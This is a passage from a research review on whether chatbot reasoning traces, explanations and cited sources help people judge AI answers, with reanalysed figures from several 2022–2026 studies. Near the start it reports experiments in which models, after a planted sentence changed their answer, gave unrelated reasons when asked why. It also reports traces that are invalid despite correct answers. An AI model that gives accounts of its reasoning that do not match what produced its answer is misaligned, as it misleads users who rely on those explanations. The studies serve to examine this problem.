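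Faithfulness is hard to measure because usually nobody knows what produced an answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, avoided this problem by supplying a cause. They asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared in more than 99% of the lists. The researchers then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's trace giving a reason to leave him out. They tested a fairly reasonable version, that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and an extreme one that expressed hatred of humans. They then asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein. They did this for 50 such lists, 100 times for each model and version.

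| Model | Item still in the list: reasonable insertion (%) | Item still in the list: extreme insertion (%) | Reply gives the inserted reason: reasonable (%) | Reply gives the inserted reason: extreme (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 43.6 | 26.4 | 35.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1 | 8.1 | 70.9 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9 | 7.8 | 14.2 | 1.0 |

The inserted sentence changed most of the lists, so the text of a trace can influence the answer. The replies to the follow-up question were much less reliable and often gave other reasons, for example that the list was meant to cover a range of scientific fields. A motivated user who asks "why?" does what the motivation questionnaire describes, but may get an explanation unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

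Some of the rates probably overstate the problem. The paper describes asking the follow-up question in every case, which would include lists that still contained the item, where the inserted reason had not worked. With the reasonable insertion, DeepSeek R1 dropped the item from 56.4% of its lists. If all the replies that gave the inserted reason were about those lists, the rate among them was 35.3 ÷ 56.4 = 63%. The same correction raises the rate for the extreme insertion only from 5% to 7%. The researchers also used a strict definition, counting a reply only if it stated the reason and presented it as the model's own. Planted sentences are an artificial cause, so replies about ordinary answers may be more or less faithful than these.

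*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that instead concerns validity. Palod and Kambhampati, who also ran the exam study, were part of the team. The experiment used computer-generated arithmetic problems, such as finding the number of organs in a salt marsh from the number of manatees in it and the number of organs in each manatee. Because a program had built each problem, another program could check whether every step of a trace used the right quantities and calculated correctly.

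The researchers trained a small model only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then gave it harder ones. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% (750 of 2,376 correct answers) at 23, the hardest level. About half of those 750 traces contained no arithmetic or formatting mistake. Most of these used the wrong quantity in a step, which a reader could discover only by comparing the trace with the problem. Such a step can still lead to the right answer, for instance when the wrong quantity happens to have the same value as the right one. Most of the other invalid traces were malformed text that the program could not interpret.

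So a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the reasoning printed above it is sound, particularly when a problem is harder than those the model learned from. The experiment does not show that the traces were unfaithful, because a trace containing the wrong quantity would be invalid but still faithful if the model really did use that quantity. Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure faithfulness, and they warn against applying the percentages to leading commercial models. Their model had 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

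They also found that text can help a model without making sense to a reader. They trained another model on traces with the first 30% of sentences scrambled. It never produced a valid trace, yet it solved 75% of 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without any trace.

### Following an explanation without understanding the system

Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The share of yes responses was 83.0% for the one-sided argument, 72.4% for the two-sided arguments, 64.0% for the summary and 56.5% for the full trace. DeepSeek R1 had produced the answers, but a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct.

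These participants understood an argument about an integral. To understand the system, they would need to know, for example, that a language model can write an equally fluent argument for a wrong answer, or that its reply to "why?" is newly generated text and not a record of what happened earlier. The tenant can follow every line of a trace about rent law without learning either fact. Knowledge of the system would also apply to later answers, whereas a trace concerns a single answer.

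Feeling that they have understood may itself make people more likely to accept an answer. When participants found a trace helpful, they judged 86.7% of the answers correct, and their accuracy was 55.8%. When they did not, they judged 35.6% correct, and their accuracy was 66.7%. However, participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

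Someone who always reads the model's reasoning could score high on motivation. But if she assumes it is a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, reading it may make her more confident without improving her understanding of the system.

### Why traces can still be useful

Traces can still be useful, because a reader can test an argument without knowing whether it produced the conclusion, just as a teacher can mark a proof without knowing how the student found it. If the trace shows that the model assumed the wrong city, the tenant has a good reason to reject the answer, whether or not that assumption led to sixty days. Lim and colleagues' results suggest that people test arguments well when the steps are short and within their competence.

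Traces are also more closely tied to answers than explanations written afterwards are. Hao and colleagues' insertions changed most of the lists, but DeepSeek V3 wrote its arguments after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so they could not have influenced the answers. The original trace is therefore better evidence about the model than its reply to a later "why?", even if the trace is less pleasant to read. Puduppully and colleagues are sceptics, but they accept that monitoring imperfect traces can be useful. On problems like those in its training, their model's traces were almost always valid.

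A reasoning trace is least useful for checking factual claims that it merely repeats. If the model has invented a statute, careful reasoning based on it does not make it real, and a tenant still has to look it up. The 208 participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) seem to have agreed, since they rated the underlying evidence as the most useful information whether or not they also saw an explanation.

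## Explanations compared with sources and other evidence

The tenant can read a chatbot's explanation to see the reasons for its answer, and she can open the statute to check the answer against a text the model did not write. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) let people do both in a fact-checking task and recorded which evidence they opened. The same experiment, with 208 participants, also appears in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Like the experiments on reasoning traces, it did not measure motivation to understand AI.

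### Evidence one click away

Participants judged eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The open model Qwen2.5-14B had labelled each claim true or false from two documents, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants saw the verdict, a certainty percentage and two boxes they could click to see the documents. They then chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research.

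The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group read an explanation of the verdict, which pointed to supporting passages in the documents. Another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which listed passages that agreed or conflicted with the claim. The third read a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the certainty. Everyone could open the documents, so the experiment can show the effect of adding explanations but not the effect of providing the documents.

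| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every document (% of people) | 83 | 57 | 55 |
| Said they used the evidence (% of decisions) | 67.8 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| Said they used the explanation (% of decisions) | 34.4 | 61.4 | 59.5 |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right (%) | 72.8 | 76.1 | 71.4 |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong (%) | 35.5 | 39.5 | 32.1 |

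All but three participants opened at least one document. The explanations were always on screen, so the only measure of their use is what participants said afterwards.

People who got an explanation read less of the evidence, but their decisions were about as good. Participants used right verdicts more often than wrong ones, by 37 percentage points without an explanation, 37 with the verdict explained and 39 with the uncertainty explained. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also reports a direct test of overreliance, with no reliable difference between the groups (p = .307). This doesn't rule out a modest effect. Overreliance was 4 points higher with verdict explanations, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 12 points if all judgments are treated as independent.

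Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled participants to evaluate the AI's output successfully. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group without evidence. Their measure of underreliance also doesn't separate rejecting a correct verdict from wanting to research it further.

A pilot study also suggests that people value evidence. The first three participants mostly read the documents and ignored the AI, because they could judge the claims without it. So the researchers changed the question from whether each claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. The final task pushed people toward the AI more than ordinary fact-checking would.

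Participants also responded to cues that were poor guides to accuracy. They used 62.6% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 46.5% of the others, although the researchers had made certainty unrelated to whether a verdict was right. The documents did not name their sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

People who trusted the system more used its verdicts more often (r = .43) and said they used the evidence less often (r = −.29). The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and use of the verdicts within all three groups, which is hard to reconcile with the positive overall correlation. These negative correlations average −.29, the same as the overall correlation for evidence use, so they are probably for evidence use instead.

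### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared answers with and without sources. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", an invented system whose text the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity. The answers included a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. Every participant saw each of these four combinations twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

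The table gives the share of answers that participants accepted. The last two columns, calculated from these shares, show how many questions people would get right if the AI were right 50% or 90% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Accuracy, AI right 50% (%) | Accuracy, AI right 90% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 | 62.7 |
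| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 | 72.1 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 | 74.2 |

Without an explanation or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. That is because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had answered wrongly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. For right answers without sources, an explanation multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.8 (p = .002), and the effect did not reliably differ for wrong answers. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Based on the raw percentages, sources multiplied the odds of accepting a right answer by about 1.35 and the odds of accepting a wrong one by about 0.6. These two effects differ reliably (p = .002), although the increase for right answers is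 not reliable on its own.

Adding an explanation to sources undid most of the sources' protection against wrong answers, raising acceptance of those answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. It also raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points. By these figures, users' decisions are most accurate with sources alone if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, they are more accurate with both, even though users catch fewer of the AI's errors.

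Participants opened sources for about a quarter of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 37.0% among those who opened a source, 24.2% among those who had sources but didn't open them, and 19.5% for answers without sources. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so opening them may not have caused the whole difference. Of those who opened a source, 63% stayed with the wrong answer, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

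Explanations also seem to satisfy curiosity. Participants wrote a follow-up question 71.4% of the time when a right answer came with neither an explanation nor sources, but only 28.2% of the time when it came with an explanation. The rate with an explanation was almost the same for wrong answers (27.6%). With sources, participants wrote follow-up questions more often when the answer was wrong (47.1%) than when it was right (34.4%). These results fit Chaiken's idea that people stop thinking once they are confident enough.

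Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the answer was yes, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = .002). Because only three questions had contradictions, and nobody assigned them at random, those questions may have differed in other ways. Acceptance with contradictory explanations was only about 3.5 points lower than for wrong answers without explanations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The contradictions seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of the explanations without making people much more suspicious than they were of answers with no explanation.

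Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean reasons why an answer is correct, without assuming that those reasons reflect how the system reached it. In a preliminary study with 16 people using ChatGPT, however, nine thought at least some of its explanations were fairly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Some thought so because the answer had numbered steps, others because it cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models rejected the idea, and one described ChatGPT as "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

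### Who decides to check

In one of these two experiments, nearly everyone opened evidence, while in the other most people ignored it. To find out what leads people to check a chatbot's answers, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to log which pages 199 people visited while answering six multiple-choice questions. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 had already answered all six, three of them incorrectly. Participants could ask it more questions, press a web search button or go anywhere else online. Half had a neutral chatbot, and half had a warm one that used emojis and began with "Amazing question!"

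Checking was largely a habit. Eighty-two people visited at least one ordinary web page (not a chatbot or an AI summary) on every one of the six questions, 63 never visited one, and only 54 did so on some questions but not others. Yet 115 people said in their written comments that they checked under certain conditions. Some may have meant other kinds of checking, but people seem to check less selectively than they believe.

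The table shows what predicted each kind of checking, with p-values in brackets. A positive coefficient means the behaviour was more likely. For trust, literacy and difficulty, the coefficient is the change in log-odds for an increase of one standard deviation.

| | Visited an ordinary web page | Visited another AI source | Wrote to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | −2.72 (below .001) | −1.18 (.003) | 0.99 (.032) |
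| Chatbot literacy | 0.58 (.201) | 0.39 (.317) | 0.35 (.425) |
| Question seemed hard for the chatbot | 0.41 (.007) | 0.20 (.159) | 0.23 (.100) |
| Warm chatbot | −0.59 (.502) | 0.24 (.751) | −0.72 (.388) |
| Chatbot's answer was right | 0.02 (.922) | −0.13 (.592) | −0.20 (.408) |

Trust mattered most. People who trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere for information and more likely to ask the chatbot further questions. They were no more likely to check when its answer was wrong, and the warm style made no reliable difference.

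The coefficient of −2.72 looks enormous because it compares people who share the same underlying tendency to check, and those tendencies vary a great deal (their variance is 28.5). A standard approximation, not in the paper, gives the average difference across people:

−2.72 ÷ √(1 + 0.346 × 28.5) = −0.83

So if half of the people with average trust visited a web page, about 30% of those one standard deviation higher would do so.

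Yazan and colleagues call this prior trust, but they measured it after the task. Someone who looked up all six answers and found three wrong would have good reason to report less trust. The link may therefore exist partly because checking affected trust. The sample also included only people willing to install a tracker, who may check answers differently from others.

### Which checks helped

Chatbot literacy did not predict checking. It did predict accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, as did none of the measures of checking.

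| Predictor of accuracy | All questions | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot literacy | 0.14 (.064) | −0.15 (.402) | 0.41 (.012) |
| Visits to other AI sources | 0.20 (.008) | 0.53 (.019) | 0.11 (.329) |
| Visits to ordinary web pages | −0.03 (.663) | −0.14 (.430) | 0.08 (.585) |
| Messages to the chatbot | 0.20 (.006) | 0.17 (.280) | 0.22 (.112) |

In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people with higher literacy were not reliably less likely to choose the chatbot's wrong answer (p = .372), which suggests a narrower benefit than the protection against overreliance that the researchers describe. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's answer could still pick another wrong one. More literate people may have been better at finding the right option once they had rejected the chatbot's.

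The results give little support to Lau and colleagues' argument that people who understand models check more. The three coefficients for literacy and checking are positive but too imprecise to show much either way. The literacy measure also relied on people rating their own familiarity with seven AI-related items, and Verí's review suggests that such ratings can be only weakly related to tested knowledge.

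The paper's recommendation to verify answers with other AI tools also needs qualifying. Visiting other AI sources was associated with higher accuracy only when the first chatbot was right, so the visits may have reassured people about correct answers without exposing wrong ones. The researchers also separated differences between people from differences within each person. People who generally consulted more AI sources were more accurate (0.29, p below .001), but a given person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual (0.00, p = .978). If the visits themselves had helped, the second figure should have been positive. It seems more likely that people who use several AI tools differ in some other way, such as being better at online research.

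This experiment put ordinary web search at a disadvantage because the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. A search could easily seem to confirm them. For example, the chatbot named Asian elephants as the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. Many websites make the same claim, although a study of bottlenose dolphins came first. Web search would probably do better on a question like the tenant's, where an official text gives the answer.

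Warmth had no reliable effect on accuracy, but people agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often (coefficient 0.72, p = .030). The coefficient for right answers was almost as large (0.66, p = .057), so the friendly style probably made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers.

### When checking is worth the effort

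*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposed earlier that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, which could explain why they check in some situations and not in others. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking take much less effort than doing the task alone. The theory was an alternative to cognitive biases, which many researchers had blamed because most experiments had found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse.

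Suppose the right answer is worth $20 to the tenant and a wrong one is worth nothing. She values her time at 50 cents a minute, and the chatbot is right 80% of the time. Accepting its answer unchecked is worth 0.8 × $20 = $16 on average. If working out the answer herself would take 30 minutes, doing so would leave her with $20 − $15 = $5, so she accepts the chatbot's answer.

Now the chatbot adds an explanation that she can check in one minute by looking at the paragraph it cites. The check costs 50 cents. In the 20% of cases where it exposes an error, she still has to do the full $15 search, which adds 0.2 × $15 = $3 on average. Checking is therefore worth $20 − $0.50 − $3 = $16.50, slightly more than accepting. The table shows results for other numbers, assuming that both checking and searching always reveal the truth.

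| Time to find the answer alone | Time to check the explanation | Value of a right answer | Accept unchecked | Find it alone | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 minute | $20 | $16 | $19 | $19.30 |
| 30 minutes | 1 minute | $20 | $16 | $5 | $16.50 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | $20 | $16 | $5 | $12 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | $100 | $80 | $85 | $92 |

In the two-minute case, she would find the answer herself even without an explanation, so an explanation cannot reduce overreliance much. An explanation reduces it most when the task is long and the check is short. If the check takes ten minutes, she goes back to accepting the answer unless more is at stake.

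Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five experiments with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. One type of explanation highlighted a path to the AI's suggested exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes but not in small or medium ones. People overrelied more when the explanation was a list of directions such as "left, up, right", which takes much longer to follow than a highlighted path. They overrelied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

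In a small exploratory test, the highlighted path changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. In another experiment, participants could give up some pay to see the highlighted path, and they gave up more when the maze was harder. Need for cognition did not reliably change how much the path helped in large mazes, perhaps because even people who enjoy mental effort found those too laborious to solve alone.

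Anyone who followed the highlighted path in the maze explanations could see every error, which is usually not possible with a chatbot's explanations. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained no contradiction, so even a careful reader needed outside knowledge to find anything wrong. Sources are more like the highlighted path, because readers can use them to check an answer. Warren and colleagues suggest that people in their task read so much evidence partly because it was on the same page and therefore easy to open.

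Trust also matters in this account, because the tenant doesn't know how often the chatbot is right and has to rely on her own estimate. If she believes it is right 98% of the time, accepting its answer seems worth $19.60 and doing the one-minute check only $19.20, so she will skip the check even if the chatbot is wrong far more often than she thinks. Motivation to understand AI might help by leading her to a better estimate. But the fixed habits that Yazan and colleagues observed suggest that many people don't recalculate for each question.

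### More appropriate reliance without better discrimination

People can make better decisions with explanations even if they don't check anything. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each car and was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. Some people in each half also got written explanations.

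| Advice shown | Right advice followed (%) | Wrong advice followed (%) | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8 | 56.2 | 61.8 |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.9 | 60.0 | 63.9 |
| Split verdicts | 72.1 | 63.6 | 63.1 |
| Split verdicts, explained | 77.4 | 64.6 | 66.9 |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions, the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points with the overall verdict and by 3.8 points with split verdicts. The combined effect was just significant in the planned one-sided test (p = .025). It came from people following the AI more. Across both formats, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% and of wrong advice from 60.0% to 62.3%. Acceptance rose more for right advice, but the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance.

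Following the AI more was bound to help here, because the AI was right 75% of the time, more often than any group. Splitting the verdicts raised acceptance of right advice by 4.9 points and of wrong advice by 6.1 points. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same changes would have lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points instead of raising it by about 2.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations described the system's reasoning but gave participants no new evidence about the car. Participants already had the photographs and specifications, and describing these in words could not establish whether the price was fair. This is compatible with the cost-benefit account, which predicts less overreliance only when an explanation makes checking easier.

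When the split verdicts agreed with each other, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation that the advice was right, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed. Both verdicts came from the same model, so one could repeat the other's mistake. A tenant who asks a second chatbot about her notice period runs a similar risk if both chatbots learned the figure from the same outdated web page.

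## Teaching students how chatbots work

An explanation or a source helps a user with one answer, but knowing how chatbots work could help with all of them. Several teaching experiments are relevant to Lau and colleagues' expectation that people with this knowledge check answers more and judge them better. The experiments don't test motivation, because everyone in the taught group gets the lesson, curious or not, and none of the researchers measured which participants wanted to understand AI.

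Two school experiments had different results. Final-year students in Estonia who read a short text about ChatGPT ignored more of its right answers and did not reliably reject more of its wrong ones. Younger students in France who attended a two-hour workshop handled a chatbot better on several measures.

### A four-minute text in Estonia

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, analysed data from 36 students aged 18 or 19. All of them read an introduction that described ChatGPT as a useful tool. The 19 randomly assigned to the lesson then read that ChatGPT predicts the next word, much as a person might complete "The dog is ___". The lesson also gave advice on writing prompts and showed screenshots of mistakes in maths, logic and history. It suggested asking a question more than once, requesting the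 reasoning and checking facts elsewhere. These students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text, while the other 17 spent an average of 0.9 minutes on the introduction.

The students then worked on eight maths puzzles from a competition for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of GPT-4o's answer, and four of the answers were wrong. In one puzzle, Emma, Ivi, Rita and Siiri are 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old in some order. Siiri's age plus Emma's is divisible by five, and so is Siiri's plus Rita's. Students had to find the sum of Siiri's and Ivi's ages. Siiri must be 12, because 12 + 3 and 12 + 8 are both divisible by five, which leaves 14 for Ivi and gives a total of 26. GPT-4o's working gave one of the four an age of 6, which is not on the list, yet 21 of the 36 students adopted its answer.

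The main outcome was whether students chose to use ChatGPT's recommendation for each puzzle. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice adopted (%) | 48.7 | 55.9 |
| Right advice ignored (%) | 36.8 | 19.1 |
| All advice adopted (%) | 55.9 | 68.4 |
| Appropriate decisions (%) | 57.2 | 62.5 |

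The difference in adopting wrong advice was not significant. The printed p-value of .236 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .47. The increase in ignoring right advice was significant (p = .025).

Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson made students generally averse to ChatGPT, because averse students would also have adopted less of its wrong advice. The students did adopt 7 points less of it, but the sample was too small to show whether that drop was real. The 95% interval, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from a drop of 27 points to a rise of 13. General aversion therefore fits the results quite well. Because the interval is so wide, the experiment also gives little support to Puppart and Aru's expectation that a larger study would not find a large effect on overreliance.

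Some of the increase in ignored advice may come from the procedure. Students who declined ChatGPT's answer had to choose from four other answers. So when ChatGPT was right, a student who clicked "no" because she wanted to solve the puzzle herself could no longer give the right answer, and the researchers counted her as underrelying. The full text ended with a reminder that ChatGPT does not replace thinking, which may have encouraged some students to try the puzzles themselves.

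The researchers also excluded five people for reading the lesson text in under 30 seconds. This rule seems to have removed careless readers only from the taught group. If careless readers tend to accept whatever they see, removing them would make the lesson appear to have increased caution.

Students who rejected wrong advice seldom found the right answer. They solved the puzzle in 22 of 69 such cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options. Many evidently doubted ChatGPT but could not solve the puzzle themselves. Students who took longer to decide rejected more wrong advice. Puppart and Aru link this to slower, more analytical thinking, but these students also rejected more correct advice, so the extra time did not clearly improve their judgment.

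Students who read the full text said it left them better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. They did not reliably report learning more about its limits, perhaps because they already knew them. These are self-reports, and nobody tested what the students had learned.

Puppart and Aru contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023), in which a five-minute text on AI reduced both overreliance and underreliance. A short text can therefore help in some settings, though that experiment did not test a chatbot.

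### A two-hour workshop in France

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 students aged about 13 to 15 at one school. Seventy-six had attended a workshop two days before the test, and 40 had not. The workshop explained how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or wrong. The class then discussed common problems in chatbot answers. In small groups, students received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. None of the practice tasks came from the test's science exercises.

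In the test, each student worked on six science exercises with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Every exercise came with a suggested prompt, which the student could use or replace. Three of the prompts were good, and three left out information needed for the exercise. The tenant would make the same mistake if she asked how much notice a landlord must give without naming her city or mentioning the rent. The exercises were on paper, so students could not paste the whole problem into the chat.

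| | Workshop | No workshop | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt (%) | 51.5 | 66.7 | .022 |
| Accepted a good prompt (%) | 74.4 | 79.2 | .385 |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt (%) | 59.2 | 27.9 | below .001 |
| Final score (out of 20) | 11.38 | 10.29 | .040 |

Workshop students accepted fewer poor prompts than other students and about as many good ones, but the difference between the groups was not reliably larger for poor prompts than for good ones (p = .228). The workshop may have made students better at telling poor prompts from good ones, or it may have made them more reluctant to accept any suggested prompt. The main analysis of follow-up questions covers only the poor prompts that students accepted, so it cannot show whether workshop students asked more questions specifically when the first answer was inadequate or asked more in general.

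The students' ratings of the chatbot's answers are better evidence that they could tell good answers from bad ones. Both groups were more likely to call an answer correct when it came from a good prompt, and prompt quality made a larger difference in the workshop group (p = .012). Students who had only become suspicious would have doubted both kinds of answer. Clerc and colleagues describe the workshop students' judgments as more accurate. However, they did not collect the chats, to protect privacy, so they could not compare a student's rating with the answer that student had received. They used prompt quality as a substitute, after checking that poor prompts usually produced poor answers.

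The difference in final scores was about a third of an exercise. GPT-4o marked the students' written answers, and its marks agreed with those of human raters on a sample. Both groups scored only a little over half of the available points, even with a chatbot's help.

Other results suggest that the workshop improved students' prompts and questions. Students without the workshop scored 4.29 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they kept it, while workshop students scored 1.61 points higher. Asking follow-up questions was associated with better answers only in the workshop group. These differences may partly reflect which students chose to change prompts or ask follow-up questions, but they fit the idea that a follow-up question helps only if the student knows what is missing.

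These outcomes concern behaviour during a task, but some were measured more directly than others. Researchers could read the final answers, but they relied on students to record their use of prompts and follow-up questions in an online form as they worked. Students who had just learned to ask follow-ups may have been more inclined to report them.

Clerc and colleagues also gave students two questionnaires, one on their views of generative AI and one on how they monitor their own thinking. Neither robustly predicted what students did with the chatbot or how well they scored, and the correlations with final scores were .01 and .04. With 116 students, a correlation of .01 has a 95% interval of about −.17 to .19, so a weak link remains possible. Lau and colleagues found a correlation of about .19 between motivation and accuracy, which is at the upper edge of that interval. Clerc and colleagues'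 questionnaires did not ask about motivation to understand AI, so the result does not test Lau and colleagues' scale, but it is a reason to be careful with self-reports in general.

### Classes, absences and chance

In the French study, the timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, rather than random assignment. The groups had similar views of AI beforehand, but the researchers did not measure their ability in science, so the workshop classes may have been better at science from the start.

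Another 27 students, roughly a quarter of those who attended the workshop, missed the test. If less engaged students were more likely to be absent, the remaining workshop group would look better than the whole. This bias may be modest, because the comparison group also included only students who came to the test. The researchers excluded 19 more students who did not finish all six exercises.

Testing whole classes also makes the results less certain than the p-values suggest. Classmates share teachers and tend to resemble one another, so 20 students from one class provide less information than 20 unrelated students. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by

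√(1 + (class size − 1) × share of variation between classes)

The main tests do not correct for the grouping of students into classes. If classes had 20 students and a tenth of the variation lay between classes, the standard errors would grow by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.1) = 1.7. The difference in follow-up questions would shrink from 3.8 standard errors to 2.2, and the difference in final scores from about 2.1 to 1.2. The class size and the share of variation are assumptions, but the calculation suggests that the increase in follow-up questions is fairly reliable and the improvement in scores is not.

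### Why the two schools' results are hard to compare

It is tempting to conclude that practice works and reading does not. That may be right, since the French students spent much of their lesson doing what the test later required, judging answers and deciding what to ask next. The Estonian students only read about it. But the experiments differed in many other ways:

| | Estonia | France |
|---|---|---|
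| Age | 18 to 19 | About 13 to 15 |
| Assignment | Random, by student | By class timetable |
| Lesson | Text, 4.3 minutes | Workshop, 2 hours |
| Time before the test | None | 2 days |
| Task | Maths puzzles | Science exercises |
| Chatbot | Screenshots of answers | Live conversation |
| Main outcomes | Adopting right and wrong advice | Using prompts, asking follow-ups, judging and writing answers |

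The workshop lasted about 28 times as long as the reading, so its effects could come from the extra time rather than from practice. The comparison students in France also had no alternative lesson. Any lively two-hour class about chatbots might have made students try harder or guess what the researchers hoped to see.

The Estonian text included practical advice, but students had little chance to use it because the test used screenshots. They could not repeat a question or ask for a clearer explanation, so the experiment could not have detected whether the lesson taught them to question a chatbot well. The French experiment had the opposite limitation, because it did not measure how often students adopted wrong answers. Better prompts might have prevented some of the Estonian students' errors, and a confidently stated wrong answer to a maths puzzle might have misled the French students just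 as easily.

To separate the effects of knowledge and practice, researchers could teach one group how models work, have a second group practise judging answers for the same length of time, and have a third split that time between the two. All three groups would then take the same test, which would include right and wrong answers and let students question a chatbot. Researchers could also measure motivation beforehand to see whether more motivated students gain more from any of the lessons.

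Longer training does not make people immune to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Their diagnostic accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

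### Knowledge without practice in judging answers

A larger experiment comes closer to testing knowledge alone. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 604 US adults to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, while the other two presented them as tools or as companions. Participants then answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", the invented system from Kim and colleagues' experiment on sources, whose answers were written by GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that divers can visit a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there.

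The study measured how often people gave the same answer as Theta. People who watched the machine video did so about as often (75.1%) as people who watched no video (75.8%), so learning how the system works did not make them more cautious overall. But it did make them respond more strongly to contradictions, and this effect was statistically reliable (p = .004). They agreed with 87.3% of the consistent answers and 57.1% of the contradictory ones, compared with averages of 85.2% and 62.3% across all four groups.

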